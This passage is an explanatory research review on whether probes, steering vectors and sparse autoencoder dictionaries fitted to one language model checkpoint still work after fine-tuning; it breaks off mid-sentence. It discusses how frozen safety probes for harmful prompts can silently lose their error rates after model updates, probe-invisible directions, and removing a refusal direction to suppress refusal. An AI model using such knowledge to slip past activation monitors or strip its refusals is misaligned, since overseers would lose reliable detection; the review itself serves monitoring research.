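# Persistence of pretrained features, probes and steering vectors through post-training and further training

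## What would it mean for a feature or a probe to persist?

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Further training, collectively called post-training, turns the base model into a chat assistant, a reasoning model or a custom version for one company. Researchers have made tools that read or alter a model's internal state, and they fit each tool to one saved version of one model. The persistence question is what happens to these tools, and to the internal structure they depend on, when further training changes the model.

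### Reading and writing a model's internal state

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process every token through a stack of layers. For each token, the network carries one vector from layer to layer, and each layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries, so the prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" produces 4,096 numbers for every token after every layer. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, written h.

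Much of interpretability research rests on the idea that models represent properties as directions in this space. In the classic example, the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests a direction for gender. A feature, in this sense, is a property of the input or of the model's state that has such a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for many such features and some clear exceptions, such as days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. It also describes how whether a property appears linear can depend on how it is defined. In a small network that learned the board game Othello from move sequences, linear classifiers told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%. Someone who tested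 only the first pair might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

A linear probe is a classifier that reads one property from h. It has a weight vector w and an offset b, and its score is

score = w·h + b,

where w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes of this kind on 450 prompts, some of which a well-behaved model should refuse ("How can I kill a person?") and some of which only share their alarming words (the Python question above). Training picks w and b so that the unsafe prompts score high and the safe ones low.

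A steering vector is a vector v that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, usually multiplied by some strength, to change what the model writes. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) added fifty times a chosen direction at layer 20 of a Gemma 2 chat model, to push it towards judging things by either their size or their kind.

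Unlike probes and mean differences, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need someone to name the property first. It learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions, far more than h has entries, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. In *EasySteer* (2025), an encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training rewards an accurate rebuild with few non-zero entries in f. Each entry of f is a latent, the method's estimate of a feature, which may be wrong. A well-known latent from Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers raised its activation, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge.

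### What happens to a model after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a much smaller set of example answers. In preference optimisation, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored by a learned judge or by checking the result of a maths problem, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation trains a model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek used distillation to make the reasoning models that Tsatsos studied. It fine-tuned existing base models, with no reinforcement learning stage, on 800,000 samples that it had curated with its own model R1.

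Many updates are much smaller. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. At rank 16, a common setting, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. As Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, quantisation methods are designed to keep the model's outputs the same for the same inputs, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. QLoRA combines the two by training an adapter on top of a quantised model.

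Researchers sometimes use "base" for models that have had more than pretraining. Duan, for example, trains probes on "base-model activations" from Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which are both instruction-tuned. Results from such a study concern updates to a finished chat model and are not direct evidence about the step from pretraining to chat. It is safer to use "base model" only for a model with pretraining alone, "source checkpoint" for the version on which a tool was fitted, whatever its history, and "successor" for any model produced by training the source checkpoint further.

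Persistence matters because a safety tool fitted to one checkpoint may end up running on another. Duan describes an "implicit contract" in activation monitoring, in which the developer trains a probe once, freezes it, and assumes that the representation it relies on will stay the same while the model changes. Probes of this kind do run in real products. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites work by Kramár and colleagues that informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. However, Shire and Kim only assume that an old probe stays in use when the model is updated. Refitting for every release means collecting labelled prompts, extracting the new model's activations and training again, so it is tempting to skip. Duan's "contract" fails after some updates, and the failure is easy to miss because the old probe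 still returns a number for every prompt.

### Measuring a probe

Using a probe as an alarm means choosing a threshold T and flagging every prompt that scores T or higher. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts flagged, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts flagged. Together, these rates make up the probe's operating point.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, so 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. AUC can be converted to d′, a sensitivity measure from signal detection theory, if the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. In that case, d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard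 normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81, and an AUC of 0.95 to a d′ of 2.33. So when AUC is already high, a small change in it can reflect a considerable change in how well the classes separate.

### Five claims under one word

"The representation survives fine-tuning" can mean any of the following, and each has its own test.

| Claim | How one would check it |
|---|---|
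| The successor has the same features | Look for the property afresh in the successor, with a new probe or with a crosscoder (a dictionary learned on two models at once) |
| The features activate on the same inputs | Run the same texts through both models and compare when, and how strongly, each feature responds |
| A frozen probe still ranks inputs correctly | Compute the old probe's AUC on the successor's activations |
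| The old threshold still gives the intended error rate | Count how many benign and harmful prompts now score T or higher |
| A steering vector still has its effect | Add the old vector to the successor and observe its behaviour |

The score formula shows how these can come apart. Take an input whose activation was h in the source checkpoint and is h + δ in the successor. The frozen probe now computes

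w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ.

If training shifts an activation by δ, the score of a fixed linear probe with direction w changes by w·δ. When δ is perpendicular to w, the score stays exactly the same, however large the shift. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 are perpendicular to w, and a random change of length 1 has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction. Training doesn't change activations at random, so this doesn't guarantee that a probe will survive, but it does explain how a model's internals can change a good deal while a probe works as before. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) generalizes this to any set of probes, defining a "probe-invisible subspace" of directions that affect none of their scores. A probe's survival is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the representation, and even ten surviving probes test at most ten dimensions.

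If w·δ is nonzero but the same for every input, the ranking of prompts doesn't change, so AUC doesn't either. But the error rates at a fixed threshold can change, as Shire and Kim stress. Suppose benign scores have mean 0, harmful scores have mean 3, and both have spread 1. The deployer has set T at 2.33, which flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the probe flags 9% of benign prompts. If the update instead subtracts 1, the probe flags almost no benign prompts but catches only 37% of harmful ones. AUC is 0.98 in all three cases.

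Ranking itself fails when w·δ differs between the classes, for instance because harmful prompts lose score and benign ones gain it, though the property may still be fully present. Tsatsos works through the case where the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotates by an angle θ and the two classes form round clouds of equal spread. The frozen probe then keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. At 30° this is 87%, which lowers an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. At 90° the frozen probe would do no better than chance, while a new probe trained on the successor would still reach 0.90. Showing that training has erased a feature therefore requires a new search of the successor, because a frozen probe's AUC can also drop when the feature's direction has only rotated.

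Finding the same direction in both models also doesn't show that it is active on the same inputs. As an invented example, a direction for violence might respond to war novels in the base model but, after chat training, mostly to requests for help hurting someone. Galichin and colleagues call this kind of change feature drift in a 2026 paper cited by Tsatsos. In the formula, w·δ is then large on some kinds of input and close to zero on others, so a test that uses only the second kind would miss the change.

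A probe at layer 20 depends only on what the first 20 layers compute, whereas a steering vector added there acts through the layers that follow. If an update changes only those later layers, the layer-20 activations for any given text stay the same, as do the probe's scores and the dictionary's latents, but adding the vector may affect the model's behavior quite differently.

The reverse can happen too, because w and v are different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sets out how each has to change when the activations do. If an update shifts every activation by the same amount, the differences between activations stay the same, so the displacement v needs no correction, but the probe needs a new offset b. If the update doubles activations along some axis, a displacement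 along that axis also doubles, while the probe's weight on it must halve to give the same scores. The paper also gives an example from work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who added a mean-difference vector to activations, where its length matters, and also removed that vector's direction from activations, which doesn't depend on its length. After an update that doubled the size of every activation, the old vector would be half as strong relative to the activations when added, but removing its direction would work as before.

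The word "same" is also difficult to apply because, as Elhage and colleagues note, the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Lee and Kondor prove a related result for the final layer. Under mild conditions, two models that give identical output scores have hidden states that differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the output layer has offsets. A probe carried over without that map can fail completely, even though the two models behave identically. Models trained separately normally have different axes because nothing in training aligns them. A successor's axes start out the same as the source checkpoint's because its training starts from that checkpoint's weights.

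## Why expect post-training to reuse what pretraining built?

According to the reuse hypothesis, post-training mostly works with the features a successor inherits from its source checkpoint, changing when they activate or how later layers use them, and rarely builds new ones. The first arguments for this came from behaviour, particularly from how little data it takes to turn a base model into an assistant.

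### A thousand examples and a good prompt

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 example answers, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They preferred LIMA to DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and to a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca trained on 52,000 examples. They often rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and alignment only selects the format for answering users.

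Later that year, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al.) showed that a fixed prompt with a few example exchanges was enough to make base models follow instructions, without further training. The paper also compared base and aligned models token by token. The most likely next token was usually the same in both, and the differences were concentrated in stylistic words, such as those in openings and safety disclaimers.

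Both results concern general assistant behaviour, where a clear and polite format matters a lot. A crowd worker comparing two such answers would rarely notice a missing ability in advanced mathematics, for example. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that these studies show that superficial methods work to a degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial. Other critics pointed to tasks on which performance keeps improving with extensive fine-tuning, which seems odd if the capability was there from the start.

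One problem with the superficial alignment hypothesis was that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace these terms with program length. They define C(T_δ) as the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, and C(T_δ | θ) as the same length when the program can also use a model's weights θ. The hypothesis then claims that, for many practical tasks, C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they built short programs containing compressed training examples, a compressed adapter or a compressed prompt, and used their lengths as upper bounds on the shortest length.

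Programs of only 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to strong performance on some of the tasks tested, which covered maths problems, translation and instruction following. Reaching the best performance from a pretrained checkpoint typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but far shorter programs reached the same level from a post-trained checkpoint. So post-training contributes something substantial, even if it is mainly easier access to what pretraining built.

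We can't tell from program length whether any features are new. One direction in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream takes about 8 kilobytes to store at 16 bits per entry, so 18 of them fit in 151 kilobytes. A short program that contains a few training examples and a training loop can also change every weight in the model.

### Looking inside fine-tuned models

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changes a model's internal mechanisms. They trained small transformers on synthetic tasks, so they knew which capabilities each model had before fine-tuning, then used probes and pruning (deleting parts of the network) to check which capabilities remained. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capability. Typically it added a thin transformation on top, which they called a wrapper, that made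 the capability seem to have disappeared. When they trained the model further on a task that needed the hidden capability, it returned within a few gradient steps. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, but these models are very different from commercial chat models.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking in Llama-7B. After reading which object is in which box, the model has to name the contents of one box. Versions of Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic were considerably better at this than the original. Prakash and colleagues located the circuit, meaning the set of attention heads that performs the task, in the original model and found that the fine-tuned versions used largely the same one. They then copied activations from a fine-tuned model into the original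 to see which step had improved. Most of the gain came from better handling of information about the position of the right box. This is good evidence for reuse where a base model can already do the task moderately well, but we can infer little from it about abilities the base model lacks.

In the third study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues found vectors in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 medium that push the output towards toxic words. They then trained the model with DPO (direct preference optimisation) until it wrote far less toxic text. The toxic vectors were almost unchanged, but activations now tended to avoid the regions that trigger them. Strengthening the triggers brought the toxic behaviour back. GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and the study covered only one behaviour and one training method.

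All three teams chose capabilities they could first locate in the original model. This let them test whether existing mechanisms survive, but it would tend to miss features with no counterpart in that model. Finding those requires a method, such as crosscoders, that compares the two models without a predefined list of properties.

### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which it includes DPO. In ten pairs of models, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In most pairs, the starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained directly from a base model for more than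 8,000 steps, and 86% of its weights were unchanged.

The changed weights were scattered through nearly every matrix in every layer. To test whether they were the ones that mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues retrained the starting model on the same data, updating only those weights. The new model scored at least as well as the first trained model, and every weight in the two models agreed to within 0.0001. With a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance.

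Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, but much of this effect comes from rounding, so it doesn't show that the training needs only a small part of the model. Training software usually stores weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values are spaced further apart as numbers get larger. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stay the same. An update to a weight w disappears if it is smaller than roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02 that is about 0.00008, and at a typical learning rate each step moves the weight by around 0.000003. Training code normally keeps a 32-bit copy in which these small changes add up, but it takes about 25 of them in the same direction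 to change the rounded value. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports the same effect in Qwen3-1.7B, where only 0.4–0.5% of the weights used to generate answers change per step.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that repeating the training in 32-bit precision produced models that performed identically, but their weight updates were no longer sparse. So the large share of weights that Mukherjee and colleagues found unchanged is partly a result of the number format.

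The gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning remains after accounting for bfloat16's uneven steps. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it stayed within 0.00001 of its original value, whatever its size. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) corrects for this and finds 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the gap to the learning rate, which has to be low to keep reinforcement learning stable. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it to the data, since a model that learns from its own answers needs less correction. In their comparisons, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left less than 8%. These explanations could both be right, and both imply that the amount of change depends on the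 training recipe. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the share of unchanged weights also falls as reinforcement learning continues.

### Why a small weight change can have a large effect

Even a small change in the weights would be weak evidence that behaviour or features had stayed the same. A neuron might multiply 4,096 inputs, each of size about 1, by 4,096 weights and add up the results. If every weight changes by a tiny amount ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the sum moves by about 64ε. If each change has the same sign as its input, the sum moves by about 4,096ε. Gradient descent produces coordinated changes of this kind. The effect passes through dozens of layers, and a slight shift in the final scores is enough to swap two close candidates for the next token. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for every later token.

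The reinforcement learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured are also less confined than "a small subnetwork" suggests. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can act on, and these updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, whereas LoRA updates have low rank by design. An update that alters a minority of the entries in a matrix can therefore still affect the response to inputs in practically any direction.

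Many weights can also change without many new features forming. For example, rotating the residual stream's axes changes nearly every weight but not the model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning is the method that changes nearly all the weights, yet it is also the method behind LIMA and the main evidence that alignment is superficial. We therefore can't infer how many features are new from how many weights changed.

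### Can training create a feature that isn't there?

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in a network simple enough for proofs. The network has two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them, and it learns a series of regression tasks. A feature in this network is one direction of the input-output map, and training adjusts its strength. The paper assumes that all tasks share the same directions and differ only in the strengths they require. Some directions matter only for the post-training task, and pretraining never learns these because ordinary pretraining data doesn't vary along them.

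Their Theorem 5.2 describes what happens next. If a feature's strength is exactly zero when post-training starts, it stays zero, however useful the feature would be. The reason is visible in a single direction. Let the two layers contribute a and b, so that the strength is ab, and let the task call for strength s. With the loss (ab − s)² and learning rate η, each training step is

a ← a − 2ηb(ab − s)
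b ← b − 2ηa(ab − s).

Each layer's update is multiplied by the other layer's value, so if both are zero, neither can change. Post-training can then improve only by changing the strength of features that pretraining learned, including ones that other tasks need at their old strength. So even in the model most favourable to reuse, the old features change in strength. Their directions stay fixed only because the shared-directions assumption rules out rotation.

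If a and b start at 0.001 instead of zero, with s = 1 and η = 0.01, both grow by about 2% a step, and the feature reaches 90% of its target strength after about 400 steps. Starting a thousand times smaller adds only another 350 steps. Feng and colleagues also prove that pretraining leaves the unlearned strengths very close to zero, but they idealise these as exactly zero when they analyse post-training. The theorem is therefore a reasonable approximation for short post-training, but it doesn't mean that the feature can never appear.

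Their experiments with real language models fit the general picture but test it only indirectly, because they measured loss without checking which features were responsible for the results. They mixed some of the post-training data into pretraining for models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. When they post-trained the 135-million-parameter model to convergence, the mixing had made almost no difference to performance immediately afterwards, but the model forgot less when later trained on something else. In OLMo-2-7B, a public model, they compared training examples that were familiar to the base model with unfamiliar ones, matched for how well the fine-tuned model performed on them. After further training on chemistry text, the model forgot the familiar examples about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.

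Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their task depends on m + 1 features, and pretraining has learned m of them. The network has one spare neuron, which points in a random direction and has small, nonzero weights. They let the output layer learn infinitely faster than the hidden layer, and in the main theorem they take the limit as the spare neuron's starting size shrinks towards zero.

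Under these conditions, each neuron turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its length. A spare neuron one hundredth the length of the others turns 10,000 times faster, because a large output weight offsets its small size and amplifies its gradient. It can align with the missing feature before the old neurons have moved noticeably. The number of examples needed grows with the input dimension d but not with m, whereas learning all the features from scratch would need on the order of m times d examples.

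The proof assumes orthogonal features, normally distributed inputs, and d at least of the order of m², so that the spare neuron is unlikely to start where it would get stuck. Using two learning speeds is very important for preserving the old features. In a simulation with 20 old features and 500 dimensions, ordinary fine-tuning at a single learning rate fitted the training data almost perfectly, but it distorted the old features and did worse on new data. The two-speed version produced almost no distortion.

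The two theorems disagree about whether a missing feature can appear because Feng and colleagues start it at exactly zero in both layers, while Boursier and Flammarion start it at a small non-zero size. The nonlinearity doesn't explain the disagreement, since a linear network with a tiny non-zero start can learn the feature, as the numbers above show, and a ReLU neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient either. The separate learning speeds explain a different result, the survival of the old features in the second theorem.

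Between "impossible" and "easy" there is a range, which Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out for diagonal linear networks, where each input dimension has its own pair of weights. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, training picks the one with the lowest total penalty, and they derive that penalty from the initial conditions. In one limit it is

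Σ (fine-tuned strength)² / |pretrained strength|,

summed over the features. Using a feature at strength 1 then costs 1 if pretraining gave it strength 1, and 100 if pretraining gave it strength 0.01. The training data can still force the network to use the expensive feature, but it will use cheap ones wherever they fit. In another limit the penalty is the plain sum of absolute strengths, which favours solutions with few features and ignores what pretraining learned.

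A network's position between these limits depends on the size of its weights before pretraining, how that size is divided between the layers, and the scale at which the output weights are reinitialised for fine-tuning. Large weights in the first layer relative to the second favour reusing pretrained features with little adaptation. At a smaller ratio the network can also refine its features, and at a still smaller one pretraining has little effect. Very large weights overall, or output weights reinitialised at a very large scale, also remove the benefit of pretraining. Feng and colleagues' exact zero is the special case in which a dimension has no pretrained strength, no leftover initial weight and an output weight reinitialised at zero.

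Anguita and colleagues tested some of this on an image classifier pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two more. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved results on new images, and the fine-tuned representation was a compressed version of the pretrained one. They caution that they didn't control how much the tasks had in common, and that their theory covers only networks with two diagonal layers.

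Large language models almost certainly don't meet the condition for impossibility. Their weights start out random, and nothing in pretraining sets the unused ones to exactly zero, so post-training has something to build on. The theory does support a strong preference for features that are already large, especially when post-training is short and the learning rate is low. Rounding strengthens that preference less than one might expect, because the threshold of |w|/256 is lowest for the smallest weights. Tiny updates can therefore most easily change the weights that pretraining used least.

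## Do feature dictionaries trained on a base model fit its chat version?

If post-training mostly reuses old features, a sparse autoencoder dictionary learned on a base model should also describe the chat model's activations well. This checks the reuse hypothesis more broadly than studies of single capabilities do, because nobody picks the dictionary's entries by hand.

### The transfer test

Researchers train one SAE on a base model's activations and another on the chat version's activations at the same layer. They then run the chat model on some text and reconstruct its activations with each SAE. They compare the base SAE's reconstruction with the chat SAE's because even an SAE trained on the chat model loses some information.

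Explained variance scores the rebuilt activation ĥ by its distance from the original:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean‖²).

A perfect rebuild scores 100%, guessing the mean activation every time scores 0%, and anything worse than that is negative. The second score depends on what the model does with ĥ. Researchers put ĥ in place of h, let the remaining layers run, and measure the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. They compare this with the loss when zeros replace the activation:

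loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

Researchers first reported this test in 2024, on the middle layer of Mistral-7B and its chat version, using text from the Pile, a large pretraining corpus. On the chat model, the base SAE recovered nearly as much of the loss as the chat SAE (98.85% against 99.01%), but it explained less of the variance (60.9% against 69.2%) and used more latents per token (126 against 101).

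### Why loss and variance disagree

Some of the disagreement between loss recovered and variance explained comes from the scale. Replacing Mistral's activations with zeros raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so an SAE could add 0.5 to the loss, which is a lot, and still score 94%. The two measures are much closer when we compare the SAEs' errors, which is fairer. The base SAE fails to recover 1.15% of the loss and the chat SAE 0.99%, so the base SAE's error is 16% larger. For variance, the errors are 39.1% and 30.8%, so the base SAE's error is 27% larger.

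The remaining difference arises because explained variance counts errors in every direction by their squared size, while the loss counts only errors that affect the model's predictions on the text being evaluated. In the same 2024 experiments, a base SAE for the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B explained much less of the chat model's variance than the chat SAE did (59.2% against 76.1%) but recovered more of its loss (97.64% against 95.75%).

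Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, saw a similar split on Gemma 2 9B, using 1,024 answers written by the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss by almost as little as the chat SAEs but explained less of the variance. The researchers speculated that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and also adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base SAE that missed those new features would explain less variance without raising the loss much more. If they are right, the losses would be nearly tied whether or not post-training had added features, so a near-tie can't show whether it did.

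Loss recovered can also be high on chat text even when an SAE causes a large relative increase in loss. When Mistral's chat model answered about 50 instructions, its loss on its own answers was only 0.16. The base SAE tripled this to 0.49, yet its loss recovered was still 97.42%. The chat SAE did only slightly better, with a loss of 0.46.

Comparing the same SAE on two models can also mislead. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that a base SAE at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B added 0.162 to the base model's loss but only 0.090 to the chat model's. The paper attributes this difference to the chat tasks being less sensitive to the SAE's errors, so the smaller increase may not mean that the SAE fits the chat model better.

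### Where transfer fails

The Mistral results above exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually long activation vectors, mainly the start-of-text marker and some newlines. Including them lowers the base SAE's explained variance on the chat model from 60.9% to 32.2%. After further training on only 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, the base SAE explained 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for the whole Gemma 3 family, starting every chat SAE from the matching base SAE.

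The base SAE transferred much worse on Gemma v1 2B. Even without the outlier tokens, it raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, and its explained variance was −1,499%. The proposed cause is that the weights of the base and chat versions differ far more than in other pairs. That is plausible, but it doesn't show what happened to the features. If chat training had left every feature intact and only added the same vector to every activation, explained variance could still be about −1,500%. This would happen if the vector were four times as long as the activations' typical distance from their mean and the SAE missed it completely.

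Not every Gemma model has this problem. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that an SAE trained on the base Gemma 2 2B added almost the same loss when applied to that model (0.863) as when applied to its chat version (0.886).

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project from an AI safety course, repeated the test on models fine-tuned for particular tasks. Explained variance fell only from 68% to 58% for a mathematics version of Mistral-7B, but from 97% to −1,027% for a Python version of Gemma v1 2B. The average cosine between the original and fine-tuned activations was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma, which suggests that this easily computed measure could predict transfer, though two models aren't enough to confirm it. The Python model was trained from Gemma's chat version, so much of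 the damage probably came from the earlier chat training. About 10% of the ordinary latents still had activations that correlated above 0.8 between the original Gemma and the Python model, so some dictionary entries can respond to much the same inputs even when the dictionary reconstructs activations badly.

Transfer also depends on layer depth. In *Llama Scope*, the base SAEs held up on the chat model everywhere except the last layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its base SAEs transferred at five layers, from the first to the 23rd, but not at the deepest, the 27th. This is plausible because post-training directly tries to change the output, and the last layers are closest to it.

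### The feature drift hypothesis

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) attribute successful transfer to feature drift, in which the features stay but activate on different inputs or with different strengths. They argue that the more obvious explanation, that base and chat activations are nearly the same, is incomplete.

The study covers six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. For each pair, SAEs were trained at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth. Each SAE has 65,536 latents, of which the 100 strongest are active on each token. The base SAEs were trained on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text and the chat SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens of conversations.

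Galichin and colleagues separated the effect of new text from the effect of a new model. Running a base SAE on conversations instead of pretraining text, while keeping the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only 2–3%, so most of the loss in quality came from the text. Overall, the base SAEs did about 9% worse than the chat SAEs, and the true gap may be larger because the chat SAEs had a quarter as much training data. The Qwen models showed hardly any gap, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

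To look for drift, they ran both models of each pair on the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. This was 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. They then calculated two ratios:

explained ratio = (squared error of the SAE's rebuild of h_chat) / (squared distance between h_chat and h_base)

intersection ratio = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in either model).

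The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstructed activation was closer to the chat model's real activation than the base model's activation was. The intersection ratio was mostly between 0.1 and 0.5, so the two models usually shared between 18 and 67 of their 100 active latents. On these tokens, the same dictionary describes both models fairly well, but often with different latents.

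The explained ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length, and a lower cosine makes it larger. Any SAE whose squared error is less than 20% of the squared length will therefore score below 1 on the selected tokens, whether or not its entries match the chat model's features. A low intersection ratio could mean that the dictionary describes the chat model badly. Galichin and colleagues rule this out by citing the small overall gap in unexplained variance, but that gap is an average over all tokens, most of which they excluded from the drift measurement.

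They also tested the hypothesis on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a refusal direction, the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and tried to rebuild it from base SAE latents. The 64 latents that responded most selectively to harmful instructions in the chat model gave a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the original. Choosing latents from the base model's activations instead gave a cosine of 0.34, and the two sets shared only five latents. Removing the direction rebuilt from the first set from the chat model's activations suppressed refusal about as well as removing the original. Adding that rebuilt direction to activations on harmless prompts produced refusals about half the time.

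This is the best evidence in the paper that old dictionary entries take on a new role, because it involves an intervention and not just a comparison of activations. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about 26% of the direction's squared length, and the rest could include something that the base model lacks. The base and chat models also received the instructions in different formats, which could explain part of the difference between the two sets of latents.

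### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task. The source checkpoint was already instruction-tuned, so the results concern updates to a chat model. At several points in training, Chopra ran held-out examples through each copy and through the original, then compared both the raw activations and the latents of an SAE fitted to the original. These were the average cosines at the end of training, with an SAE of about 262,000 latents:

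| Task | Raw activations, layer 7 | SAE latents, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | SAE latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the meaning changes a lot even though the raw activations are stable. But either measure could be misleading, so we should check what each one is sensitive to.

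A high cosine can hide the complete replacement of a small component. Suppose an activation is h = (10, 1, 0), where the first entry is some large component common to most tokens and the other two are concepts. After fine-tuning it becomes (10, 0, 1). The first concept has gone and the second has taken its place, yet the cosine is

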